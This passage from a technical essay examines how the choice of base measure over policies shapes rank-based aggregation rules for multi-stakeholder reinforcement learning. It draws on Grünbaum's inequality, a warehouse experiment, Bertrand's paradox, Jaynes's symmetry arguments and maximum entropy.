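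The argument does not depend on individual i's preferences, so the same policy works for everyone at once. It also extends to some nonlinear preferences. Milosevic and Scherf discuss objectives such as exploration and diversity, which depend on the whole pattern of frequencies. If an individual's utility is concave in the frequencies, the policies they strictly prefer to the centroid form a convex set that does not contain the centroid. Some hyperplane through the centroid has that whole set on one side, so the set takes up at most 1 − 1/e of the volume.

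For indivisible goods, Babichenko and colleagues found a corresponding figure half as large, and their result depended on the Erdős matching conjecture in combinatorics. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the centroid can be a poor choice in practice because it ignores everyone's preferences. In some cases, there is a policy that each person prefers to 99% of all policies.

The simplest example in which no policy can give everyone a rank above the guarantee has one state, ten actions and ten individuals, each of whom dislikes a different action. The polytope is a simplex with D = 9, and a policy that takes a person's disliked action with probability x has rank (1 − x)^9 for that person. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so some action has probability at least 1/10, and the policy's rank for the person who dislikes that action is at most 0.9^9, or about 0.387. Taking each action with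 probability 1/10 gives everyone exactly this rank.

If the base measure counts only the ten deterministic policies, each with a weight of 1/10, no policy gets a rank above 0.1 from the worst-off person. Every policy uses at least one action with positive probability. The person who dislikes that action prefers the policy to at most one of the ten, the one that always takes that action, and so gives it a rank of at most 0.1.

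### How far the guarantee depends on the measure

Under any base measure, some policy gives each of ten people a rank of at least 0.1 − ε, for any small ε > 0. With n people, the policies whose rank for a given person is below 1/n − ε have a total weight of at most 1/n − ε, so n such sets cannot cover the whole space and some policy lies outside all of them. Voting theorists have a similarly general version of the proportional veto core. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) credits Kizilkaya and Kempe with a definition that allows any weights on the options and the voters. The paper uses weights that depend on how many voters approve of each option.

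A second bound depends on the dimension instead of the number of people. *A generalization of Grünbaum's inequality in RCD(0,N)-spaces* (Brunel, Ohta and Serres, 2024) gives bounds for three cases. For an arbitrary measure in D dimensions, some point has at least 1/(D+1) of the weight in every half-space that contains it. With equal weights on the corners of a simplex, as in the ten-action example, no point does better. For the uniform measure on a convex body, the bound rises to (D/(D+1))^D. For any log-concave measure, meaning one whose density has a concave logarithm, it is at least 1/e. The smallest weight of any half-space containing a point is called the point's Tukey depth. A policy's Tukey depth is the lowest rank it could have for any person with linear returns.

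| Base measure | Rank that some policy gives everyone | With 1,000 individuals and D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | at least 1/n, and at least 1/(D+1) | 0.001 |
| Log-concave | at least 1/e | 0.368 |
| Volume | at least (D/(D+1))^D | 0.368 |

For two people, the general bound of 1/n is already 1/2, so the geometry adds nothing. It starts to matter with three.

Fradelizi and colleagues credit the log-concave case to Lovász and Vempala, but their own proof also covers it if the logarithm replaces the D-th root. The average logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1 is −1, which gives a guarantee of e^(−1), or 1/e. This case matters here because it includes many measures besides volume. For example, a base measure could be densest at the policy a community already follows and thin out around it like a bell curve, and the guarantee would still be 1/e. The guarantee shrinks for measures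 further from log-concave, which Fradelizi and colleagues index by a number s, with s = 0 for the log-concave case. Their bound is 0.25 at s = −1/2 and falls to 0 as s approaches −1.

The guarantee does not generally hold under the per-state uniform measure. Suppose a system makes three Left-or-Right choices in a row each round, with eight possible endings, and each of eight people dislikes a different ending. The max-quantile rule selects an even split under both measures, because any other policy reaches some ending more than 1/8 of the time and lowers the rank for the person who dislikes it. By volume, the even split has a rank of (7/8)^7, or 0.39, for everyone. Under the per-state uniform measure, the probability of a given ending is the product of three numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This product is at least 1/8 only 34% of the time, so the rank is 0.34, already below 1/e.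 With ten choices in a row and 1,024 people, the rank is 0.37 by volume and 0.16 under the per-state uniform measure, where it falls towards zero as the number of choices grows.

A better guarantee is not a reason to choose volume or any other measure, because it does not in itself benefit anybody. Here the policy is the same in both cases and gives every person the same return, and only the guarantee differs. If a better guarantee were a reason, the best measure would put 99% of its weight on a single arbitrary policy and spread the rest over the polytope. That measure has full support, and it guarantees everyone a rank of at least 0.99 because the favoured policy ties with itself.

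The guarantee is more useful to someone who already accepts volume for other reasons. They can promise every member of a population a rank of at least 0.37 before learning how many members there are or what they want, and can treat any policy that gives a member a lower rank as unfair.

### What the geometry does for computation

Convexity also makes the distribution of returns single-peaked. The policies that give an individual a return of exactly v form a slice of the polytope, and by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the (D − 1)-th root of the slice's volume is a concave function of v. As v increases, the volume can therefore rise and then fall, but it cannot rise again after falling. So the rank F_i is convex in the return up to the peak and concave after it.

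This helps with the Borda rule, because maximizing a sum of concave functions over a polytope is a standard problem with fast algorithms. Alamdari and colleagues can find the best policy for the Borda rule this way if it gives everyone a return beyond their own peak, which they assume but do not prove. Otherwise, they round returns to multiples of a small step ε and use a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It needs 1/ε such variables for each individual. They leave open how hard it is to find the best policy for the Borda rule in general. But they show that a policy with a rank of at least q for everyone gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score, since no score can exceed the number of individuals.

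The max-quantile rule is easier to compute. For a proposed rank q, the algorithm finds each individual's threshold, the return at which F_i equals q. A linear program then checks whether any point of the polytope meets all the thresholds, and a binary search raises q if one does and lowers it if none does. The veto core is equally simple to compute, because each individual's veto cuts off part of a polytope and leaves a smaller polytope. Both procedures need volumes only to find thresholds, and Dyer, Frieze and Kannan's randomized algorithm approximates the volume of a convex body to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

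Approval voting ranges from trivial to intractable, depending on the threshold α. At 1/e or below, everyone approves of the centroid. Above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of other hard problems. At α = 1, where individuals approve only of their favourites, even an approximate answer is hard to find. The proof of this last result translates the problem of finding the largest group of people in a graph with no lines between them. Each state stands for a line between two people and offers two actions, one for each of them. Each person wants their own action in all of their states, so two people can both have their favourite policy only if no line joins them. The policy with the most approvals therefore identifies the largest such group. In practice, a mixed-integer program with one 0-or-1 variable per individual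 handles approval voting well enough.

These hardness results also apply to the per-state uniform measure, so they do not count against volume in particular. The proofs use environments where the next state is random whatever the system does, so the system spends equal time in every state. The frequencies are then the action probabilities divided by the number of states, which makes the two measures coincide.

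Most of the computational benefits do not count in favour of volume either. The linear and mixed-integer programs work because returns are linear on the polytope. They take the thresholds as given, and we can estimate the thresholds for any base measure we can sample from by checking what share of the sampled policies falls below each return. We can therefore optimize over the polytope while measuring rank with a different base measure. The Dyer–Frieze–Kannan algorithm is an advantage of volume, but sampling from the per-state uniform measure is even easier, since it requires only random numbers.

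### The warehouse experiment

In the warehouse model that Alamdari and colleagues used to test their rules, a warehouse that the inspector doesn't visit moves from normal to risky, and from risky to an incident, with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8 at each step. A visit returns the warehouse to normal and gives everyone a penalty of 1. Individuals also receive a penalty for each step that a warehouse they care about has an incident. This penalty is a base amount between 100 and 250, which depends on the warehouse, multiplied by the individual's personal scale, a random multiple of 0.25 up to the number of individuals.

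The experiment compares four rank-based rules with two that use returns directly. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of returns. The egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest return, then the second lowest, and so on. To judge the results, the researchers rescaled each individual's return to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. They then computed the Gini index, where lower means more equal, and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the rescaled returns, where higher is better. The figures below are averages over ten random instances.

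| Rule | Gini, 5 individuals | Nash, 5 individuals | Gini, 10 individuals | Nash, 10 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

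The five individuals each care about a different warehouse, and the ten each care about a random set of warehouses. The max-quantile rule gives the most equal results in both cases, though with ten individuals it has the lowest Nash welfare of the four rank-based rules. The utilitarian rule does very badly with five individuals because it almost ignores one of them.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The two rules that use returns worked with the raw rewards, including their random scales. With ten individuals, the scales run from 0.25 to 10, so an incident can count forty times as much for one person as for another. The poor results of these rules confirm that adding up arbitrary units is a bad idea, which nobody disputes. The experiment omits the natural competitor to ranks, a rule that maximizes the sum or the minimum of the rescaled returns, even though fairness is measured with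 those same returns. Anyone who accepts the Gini index and Nash welfare as tests here also accepts that rescaled returns are comparable between people, and could maximize Nash welfare directly.

The approval rules also depend partly on the units of the returns. Many policies usually tie for the most approvals, and the researchers chose among them by maximizing the sum of returns. They observe that the approval rule approaches the utilitarian rule as α falls to zero, which suggests that they summed raw returns.

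It is also unclear whether the ranks were volume ranks, because the researchers do not say in the paper how they drew their 500,000 random policies, although their code is public. With 243 states and five free probabilities in each, the polytope has 1,215 dimensions. A standard way to sample uniformly from such a polytope is the hit-and-run algorithm, which starts from a point inside, picks a random direction, jumps to a random point on the line through the polytope in that direction, and repeats. Meeden, Lazar and Geyer (2024), in *Package {polyapost}*, describe software that does this for polytopes inside a simplex, such as occupancy polytopes.

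If the researchers instead drew random action probabilities state by state, their ranks are probably higher than the true volume ranks. With mid-range probabilities of deterioration, an inspector who chooses among the six actions at random leaves each warehouse with an unresolved incident about 58% of the time. The performance of policies drawn state by state varies around this poor level. The volume measure favours policies that divide their time more evenly between the 243 states, and a given warehouse has an incident in only a third of those states. A typical policy by volume is therefore likely to be harder to beat. The density formula that follows from Müller and Montúfar's derivative could in principle convert one sample into the other by reweighting, but this would not work here. The density contains the fifth power of the frequency of each of the 243 states, so a few of the 500,000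 policies would get nearly all the weight.

The fitted curves make the question harder to settle. In so many dimensions, the returns of random policies bunch tightly around their average, so a good policy's rank depends largely on the upper tail of the fitted curve. To the extent that the curves have the same shape for everyone, two people give a policy equal ranks when their returns are the same number of standard deviations above average. The max-quantile rule then amounts to an egalitarian rule on returns measured in standard deviations above average, which would explain its low Gini index without any reference to shares of policy space.

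### The list of states and actions

Affine invariance preserves ranks when the same polytope is redescribed, but not when the actions are listed differently, because that produces a different polytope. In the lamp example, listing ten shades instead of one moved the max-quantile policy from 50% to 93% Right, although nobody cared about the shades. Critics of volume can fairly say that the measure is unique only after the modeler has made the important choices.

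Defenders can answer that the list of actions records what the system can do, so it is not arbitrary. They can add that ten shades of light are ten different behaviours, and that a designer who fixes the measure before asking anyone's opinion should not assume that nobody will care about the difference. This argument has some force where the actions are naturally distinct, but much less for a dimmer switch, whose range the modeler could divide into ten steps or a thousand.

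A better reply is to measure volume in a smaller space. Each policy has a list of n returns, one for each individual, and because returns are linear in the frequencies, the possible lists also form a convex polytope. Volume in this polytope is unaffected by differences between policies that nobody cares about, because such policies have the same list. Doubling one person's rewards stretches the polytope along one axis and leaves the ranks unchanged. Grünbaum's inequality still applies, with a dimension no greater than the number of people. For the two people who disagree about the lamp, the polytope is a line segment, and the max-quantile rule selects an even split however many shades there are.

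This version also removes much of the damage that unwanted actions do to the Borda rule. In the earlier example, 99 people want action *a*, one wants action *b*, and nobody wants the other 98 actions. The Borda rule gives *b* a probability of about 49% when volume is measured on the occupancy polytope. In the space of returns, only the probabilities of *a* and *b* matter, so the polytope is a triangle and a probability of x has a rank of 1 − (1 − x)². The sum of ranks is highest when *b*'s probability is exactly 1%.

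The drawback is that the measure now depends on people's preferences. If a newcomer who wants a third action joins, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the rank of a 5% chance of *a* rises from 0.10 to 0.14 for the 99 people whose preferences have not changed. The designer can no longer fix the measure before learning anyone's preferences, and a person may be able to shift everybody's ranks by claiming to care about something new.

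## Bertrand's paradox and the search for one uniform measure

The problem of spreading weight evenly over a continuum is much older than policy aggregation. In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published several puzzles to show that choosing "at random" among infinitely many possibilities has no definite meaning. Responses to them include the most developed attempts to find a single correct uniform measure.

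### Three answers about one chord

In the best-known puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference. Somebody draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

In the endpoint construction, one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle and every direction is equally likely. The two sides that meet at the corner divide the available 180° into three angles of 60°. The chord is longer than a side only if it falls in the middle angle, so the probability is 1/3.

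In the radius construction, we pick a radius, choose a point on it uniformly, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

In the midpoint construction, we choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls within a concentric circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

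The wine-and-water puzzle, associated with the mathematician Richard von Mises, needs less geometry. A glass holds a mixture that is at least a quarter wine and at least a quarter water. How likely is it to contain at most two parts wine to one part water? The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3, and if it is uniformly distributed, the probability that it is at most 2 is 5/8. The ratio of water to wine has the same range, and the mixtures in question are those where it is at least 1/2. If this ratio is uniformly distributed instead, their probability is 15/16. If the share of wine is uniformly distributed, the probability is 5/6.

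The delivery van is an example of the same puzzle. The probability p of sending the van is the ratio of the hours it spends out to the hours it spends at the depot, like the ratio of wine to water. The round frequency y is a share of all hours, like the share of wine in the glass. The per-state uniform measure is uniform in the ratio p, while the volume measure is uniform in the share y.

### What the paradox shows

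All these answers use the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named and stated in 1921. According to the principle, alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to favour one over another. This works well for the six faces of a die. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, shows that for a continuum we must already have a measure μ on the set X of possibilities. If we have no reason to distinguish between sets of equal measure, we can then give each set A the probability μ(A)/μ(X), but the principle does not provide μ. Ranks have the same structure, since F_i(π) is the measure of one set of policies divided by the measure of all of them.

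Shackel identifies two ways to rescue the principle. A defender can argue that Bertrand ran several questions together, each with its own answer, or that he asked one question with only one right answer. If both defenses fail, the principle gives contradictory answers to a single clear question, so it is false as a general rule.

The first rescue makes the principle of indifference unnecessary, as van Fraassen points out in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). The principle was meant for cases where nobody has told us which quantity is uniform, so we no longer need it if we must be told that before we can answer.

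Another suggestion is to weight the measures equally and average their results. In the van example, the resident's two ranks of the policy p = 1/2 are 2/3 and 1/2, so the average would be 7/12. But there are infinitely many other measures, and averaging over them requires a measure on the set of measures. Shackel argues that choosing this measure raises Bertrand's paradox again, and that this leads to an endless regress.

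*The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the principle of indifference a more modest reading, as a constraint requiring only that rotating the circle leave the distribution of chords unchanged. All three constructions satisfy this constraint, and the work proves that every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with it.

### Jaynes's reply

The physicist Edwin Jaynes attempted the second rescue in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). He noted that Bertrand had not specified the circle's size or position, or the direction from which someone views it. If the question has a single answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these. Jaynes pictured the chords as formed by long straws tossed onto a circle on the floor, and worked out what each requirement implies for r, the distance from the circle's centre to the chord's midpoint.

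Rotation makes every direction equally likely but leaves open the distribution of r, the midpoint's distance from the centre. Scaling restricts that distribution by comparing the circle with a smaller one that has the same centre. Every straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger one, so the large circle's distribution of midpoints determines the small circle's. The small circle also poses the same problem as the large one, so its distribution must be a scaled-down copy. Both conditions hold only if the probability that the midpoint lies within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^q, where R is the larger circle's radius and q is some positive number.

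The endpoint construction does not have this form, so the scaling requirement rules it out. The radius construction has q = 1 and the midpoint construction has q = 2. The probability of a long chord is 2^(−q), so the rotation and scaling requirements together still allow any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Jaynes determined q by shifting the circle. A straw can cross two overlapping circles of the same size, and its chords in the two circles have different midpoints. He required the midpoints to have the same distribution within each circle, and showed that this is possible only if q = 1, which makes the answer 1/2.

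Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution closely. Jaynes explained that any other distribution would change if the circle were moved slightly, and that nobody tossing straws from that height has the skill to produce such differences.

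Jaynes concluded that we should apply indifference to whole problems rather than to events. Two problems that look the same, given what we know, should get the same answer. But he did not see how to apply this to the wine and water puzzle, which he suspected leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting requirements.

Van Fraassen's chapter shows where the method works and where it fails. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that an edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2 if length is uniform, 1/4 if the area of a face is uniform, and 1/8 if volume is uniform. If the answer must not depend on the unit of length, we get a measure that gives equal weight to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of an edge of at most 2 cm is then 0.63, whether we calculate it from lengths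 or from areas.

The philosopher Peter Milne applied the same measure to wine and water. If a glass is between 10% and 90% water, the probability that it is at least half water is 0.27 when calculated from the share of water, but 0.5 when calculated from the ratio of wine to water. The measure gives consistent probabilities for cubes because areas and volumes are powers of length. Converting a ratio into a share also involves addition, which changes the probabilities. The relation between action probabilities and frequencies involves addition too, as in the van example, so giving equal weight to equal ratios would still produce different results for the two.

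### Is the symmetry in the problem?

Shackel objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. The requirement about shifted circles makes sense if each chord is part of a long line that crosses many circles, as a straw does. Bertrand asked about chords of a circle, and his question doesn't link a chord of one circle to a chord of another.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers by requiring that rotating, scaling or shifting the circle make no difference to the probabilities. Jaynes throws straws at the circle, so shifting the circle leaves the line in place but changes the chord's midpoint, and the answer is 1/2. Suppose we instead throw a dart through the middle of a straw and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we shift the circle, the dart stays where it is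 but the chord changes. The shift requirement then makes the midpoint uniform over the circle's area, and the answer is 1/4. If we choose an endpoint and a direction with two spins of a needle, the same symmetries give 1/3.

Drory also repeatedly balanced a pointed stick upright on the circumference of a circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords, or 34%, were longer than a side of the triangle. That is close to 1/3 and far from 1/2 and 1/4. Jaynes's experiment therefore confirms a prediction about tossed straws, but it does not show that tossing straws is the right way to choose a chord.

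Other critics find fault with Bertrand's constructions. Rowbottom (2013), in *Bertrand's paradox revisited*, compares drawing a chord to cutting a cake and argues that none of the constructions considers all the possible cuts. Rowbottom thinks this makes the paradox harder to solve. The philosopher Franz Brentano had raised a similar worry in a 1915 manuscript and proposed a correction meant to make every construction give 1/4. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, shows that Brentano's correction for the radius construction gives 1/7 when applied to the endpoint construction.

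Shackel would also exclude the midpoint construction because it gives the set of all diameters probability zero. But the other two constructions do the same, so this argument would exclude all three.

The principle still has defenders. Gyenis and Rédei (2012), in *Defusing Bertrand's Paradox*, use the Haar measure, which generalizes the uniform measure to any suitable group of transformations. They accept that relabelling the outcomes can turn a uniform measure into a non-uniform one, but deny that this changes the probability of any event or undermines the principle. They also argue that the principle cannot guarantee that its probabilities describe or predict anything correctly. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, hold that the problem has a unique solution once we state it unambiguously and apply indifference at the level where the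 randomization really happens.

In the book *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024), which shares its title with the earlier article, Shackel proposes a more general principle that restricts when indifference applies. Shackel and Rowbottom argue in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle* (2020) that maximum entropy, which many Bayesians prefer to indifference, does no better with the chords.

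Drory's argument seems decisive on the narrow point that symmetry alone does not select 1/2. The requirement that the answer stay the same when the circle moves becomes an equation only once someone decides what stays fixed during the move, and that decision comes from the procedure for drawing chords.

### Relabelling actions

The most obvious symmetry among policies is that the names of the actions should not matter. With one state and m actions, there are m! ways to reorder the names. These reorderings form a finite group, which restricts the measure much less than Jaynes's continuous transformations do. Averaging any measure over the m! orderings gives a measure that relabelling leaves unchanged.

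The symmetric Dirichlet distributions are a convenient family of such measures. For three actions a, b and c, their density is proportional to (p_a · p_b · p_c)^(α − 1), where p_a, p_b and p_c are the action probabilities and α is a positive number. Setting α = 1 gives the uniform measure. A large α concentrates the weight near the policy that chooses all three actions with equal probability, and a small α concentrates it near the three deterministic policies.

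Suppose one individual wants a and another is equally happy with b or c. Let x be the combined probability of b and c. The two individuals have opposite preferences about x, so the max-quantile rule selects the median of x. At α = 1, the median is 0.707, the same as with two versions of Right in the branching example. At α = 1/2, where the Dirichlet distribution is the Jeffreys measure, the second individual's rank is 1 − √(1 − x). This equals 1/2 at x = 0.75, so the median is 0.75.

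| α | Probability of b or c selected | Probability of a selected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1/10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

As α grows, nearly all policies get close to the equal mixture, so x tends to 2/3. As α approaches 0, nearly all policies use a single action almost all the time. In two thirds of them that action is b or c, so the median lies among those policies and x tends to 1. Depending on α, the person who wants a gets it between a third of the time and almost never, even though all these measures treat the three actions alike.

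If relabelling the actions leaves a measure unchanged, the median probability of action a is at most 1/2. At most one of the three actions can have a probability above 1/2, so by symmetry at most a third of the weight can lie on policies that use a more than half the time. Any median below 1/2 is still possible. For example, we can get 0.4 by putting nearly all the weight close to the policies that use two of the actions 40% of the time each and the third 20% of the time.

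With only two actions and two people who want opposite things, symmetry under relabelling is enough to determine the outcome. Every symmetric measure has its median at an even split, so we don't need to choose α.

We cannot narrow the range for three actions by also requiring that it not matter whether the modeler lists b and c as two actions or as one, because no measure can satisfy both this requirement and invariance under relabelling. Invariance under relabelling makes the average probability of a equal to 1/3 when there are three actions and 1/2 when there are two. Jaynes suspected this kind of conflict in the wine-and-water puzzle.

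In a system with several states, relabelling often does even less to narrow the choice of measure. The van's two actions have different consequences, so swapping their names does not produce an equivalent problem. In the branching example, relabelling the indistinguishable versions of Right does not affect how the weight is split between Left and Right.

### A scaling requirement for policies

A version of Jaynes's scaling argument singles out one measure over policies. Suppose a noise regulation limits the van to a quarter of all hours, half its previous maximum. The resident still wants as many rounds as possible and the neighbour as few, so their disagreement is a half-size copy of the original. We might therefore require the compromise to stay in the same relative position.

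Under the volume measure, the max-quantile rule has the van out for half of the permitted maximum, both before and after the regulation. Under the per-state uniform measure, the rule first selects p = 1/2, which has the van out a third of the time, or 67% of the maximum. The regulation then limits p to 1/3, so the rule selects p = 1/6, which has the van out a seventh of the time, or 57% of the new maximum.

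Among measures with a continuous and positive density, only volume meets this requirement for every scaled-down copy of the occupancy polytope. If we shrink the polytope towards a policy v in its interior, the requirement makes the density at each policy's new position a fixed multiple of the density at its old one. The policy v does not move, so the multiple must be 1. We can shrink far enough to bring every policy as close to v as we like, so by continuity every policy must have the same density as v.

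Drory's objection applies here too, because each measure passes the test in its own coordinates. If the regulation instead halves the range of p, from 1 to 1/2, the per-state uniform measure keeps the compromise halfway along the permitted range, while the volume measure moves it from a third of the way along to two fifths.

However, people's preferences give us a reason to choose the scale of frequencies, because it matches how everyone values lotteries between policies. Bertrand's problem gives us no similar reason to choose a particular scale, so the case for a natural measure is stronger for policies than for chords.

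In the van example, the argument relies on preferences between lotteries, although ranks were meant to need only the ordering of policies. The resident always prefers more rounds, and this ordering fits both scales equally well, so only preferences between lotteries can distinguish them. The problem disappears when the polytope has two or more dimensions, because the orderings of all possible individuals then determine the scale. Only affine maps keep everyone's sets of equally good policies flat and parallel.

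Like the earlier argument from shifts, this one takes the modeler's list of states and actions as given. Anyone who denies that equal changes in frequency are equally large can reject the argument.

### Belief and influence

In Bertrand's question, somebody draws a chord that we have not seen, and the probability expresses how strongly we should believe that it is long. In policy aggregation, nobody draws a policy, and the designer may know exactly which policies are possible and what each one does. A policy's rank equals the probability that it does at least as well as a random policy, but this is only a way of describing the share of policies, weighted by the base measure, that it matches or beats. The base measure distributes influence, because it helps to determine how far each person's preferences move the collective choice.

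A random chord cannot have both a 1/3 and a 1/2 probability of being long on the same evidence, so a principle that implies both must be false. If no policy is drawn at random, this contradiction does not arise, and a policy can rank differently under different measures, just as a party can win under one electoral system and lose under another.

A designer who averages over all the measures still has to choose how to weight them. That choice is also arbitrary, and averaging over the possible weightings would require yet another set of weights.

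Several of the replies to Bertrand do not carry over to policy aggregation, because they rely on a random draw. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that a physical device such as a well-rolled die fixes the probabilities unambiguously. Policy aggregation has no such device, so we cannot apply indifference where the randomization happens, as Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi do. Nor can we run an experiment like Jaynes's or Drory's to find out which measure is correct. Gyenis and Rédei defend the principle of indifference partly by appealing to how scientists use probability to model phenomena, but a distribution of influence does not model any phenomenon.

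Evidence also cannot correct a base measure the way it often corrects a poor starting belief. Two people who begin with different probabilities often come to agree as evidence accumulates, so their starting points gradually matter less. A base measure, however, affects the last decision as much as the first.

A designer could create a random draw, for instance by training a system many times from random starting points, and use the resulting distribution of policies as the base measure. Experiments could then estimate that measure. But this would not justify giving more weight to the policies that training produces more often when people's interests conflict.

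Van Fraassen objected that naming the uniform quantity in advance makes the principle of indifference redundant. This is a serious objection for belief, because deciding to treat the ratio of wine to water as uniform gives nobody a reason to expect one mixture over another. But a group that has to divide influence among its members can answer the objection, because it can decide how to divide that influence, as it might decide on a quorum or voting weights.

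## Maximum entropy and measures from information geometry

Many Bayesians have replaced the principle of indifference with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. For a finite list of options with probabilities p_1, …, p_n, entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

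Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives the example of an impurity atom that can sit at any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments show that it is more likely to be at some sites than others, by a known amount. Many distributions fit this result, and maximum entropy selects the most even of them. Jaynes justifies using entropy rather than another measure of evenness on the grounds that, if we place the atom many times and record how often it lands at each site, the highest-entropy pattern of frequencies can come about in the greatest number of ways.

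A designer who knows what a system can do, but not what anyone wants from it, might hope to get a base measure from the principle of maximum entropy. For a finite list of policies, the principle gives every policy the same weight, so measuring volume amounts to counting policies, but the principle is difficult to apply to a continuum of policies.

### The reference density

The obvious continuous version of entropy replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ f log f, where f is the density of the distribution. Its value depends on the coordinates. In the van example, if we describe policies by the probability p of sending the van, the per-state uniform measure has higher entropy (0) than the volume measure (−0.08). If we describe the same policies by the share y of hours the van is out, the volume measure has higher entropy (−0.69) than the per-state uniform measure (−0.77).

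Jaynes points out that nobody ever derived this integral as a measure of information. To find the right formula, he approximates the continuum by a finite set of points, uses the ordinary entropy, and lets the number of points grow. The result is

H = −∫ f(x) log( f(x)/m(x) ) dx,

where m(x) is the density of the points near x. Changing coordinates changes f and m by the same factor, so H stays the same.

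If we know only the range of possible policies, the distribution with the highest H is m itself. This is the per-state uniform measure if the points are evenly spaced in p, and the volume measure if they are evenly spaced in y. Maximum entropy therefore can't choose the base measure for the designer, because it requires one as an input. Jaynes accepts this point about probability, where he calls m the distribution of "complete ignorance" and says that some other principle has to supply it.

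Maximum entropy has more effect when the base measure must satisfy a constraint. Suppose everyone agrees that, in the branching example with ten versions of Right, the average policy under the base measure should go Right half the time. The per-state uniform measure already satisfies this. If the reference measure m is the volume measure, maximum entropy multiplies its density by a decreasing exponential function of r, and the policy that the max-quantile rule selects falls from r = 0.933 to r = 0.485. The two reference measures now lead to nearly the same selected policy, but they still give minorities different amounts of influence. Under the proportional veto core, a 10% minority on either side gets its way about 30% of the time with the volume measure as reference, and 10% of the time with the per-state uniform measure.

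A group could also require the average policy to be the one it already follows. With volume as the reference, the maximum-entropy density is the exponential of a linear function of the frequencies, so it is log-concave, and the existing policy has a rank of at least 1/e for everyone. This is a coherent way to build respect for the status quo into a base measure, but maximum entropy only combines the group's constraint with a reference density that comes from the geometry.

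### Entropy and the chords

Shackel and Rowbottom examine whether maximum entropy could settle Bertrand's puzzle without a reference measure. Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all possible distributions on the chords seems impartial.

They argue that it fails because entropy has no upper limit over such a large collection. Suppose all the distributions with unlimited entropy agreed on the probability of a long chord. Each has a mirror image that swaps the long chords with the rest, so the probability would have to be 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for chords shorter than half a side of the triangle and 1/2 for chords between half a side and a full side. These two groups contain all the chords that are not long, so their total probability would be both 1/2 and 1. If we exclude the distributions with unlimited entropy, the endpoint and radius constructions tie for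 the highest entropy on this argument, because each is uniform in its own terms, but they disagree about the probability of a long chord.

The paradox about unlimited entropy does not carry over to policies once someone has fixed m, because H can then never exceed its value at m. Rival uniform distributions still tie, however, and we cannot break the tie by comparing entropies across coordinates, since these depend on the units. The volume measure has an entropy of −0.69 if y is a fraction of all hours and 3.91 if y is a percentage. The per-state uniform measure has an entropy of 0 in terms of p, so the unit chosen for y determines which measure has the higher entropy.

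Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, applies maximum entropy to the chords, but must first decide which quantity is the "primary variate" to which the principle applies. That decision amounts to choosing m.

Jaynes finds m with the symmetry method that he later applied to the chords. One of his 1968 examples concerns an unknown probability θ, such as the chance that an experiment succeeds. He imagines a large population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about θ and all use Bayes's theorem to update on the same new evidence. If the population as a whole is completely ignorant, the evidence should leave the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged, and the only density with this property is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

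This density has an infinite total because too much of it lies near 0 and 1. Jaynes defends this concentration with the example of a chemist who sees one sample of an unknown compound dissolve in water and concludes that every sample will. The density supports this inference, but it would be useless as a base measure. If we cut it off a billionth away from each end to make the total finite, every van policy with p between 0.1 and 0.9 has a rank between 0.44 and 0.56 for both the resident and the neighbour. The density is derived from a symmetry in how beliefs respond to evidence, and policies do not respond to evidence in this way.

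### The highest-entropy policy

In reinforcement learning, "maximum entropy" usually refers to the policy that randomizes its actions as much as possible, which is a single point in policy space. A maximum entropy base measure is a distribution over the whole space, and most of the policies it covers may be far from random. The distinction matters because someone could try to avoid the problem of the reference density by starting from the most random policy, whose actions form a finite list.

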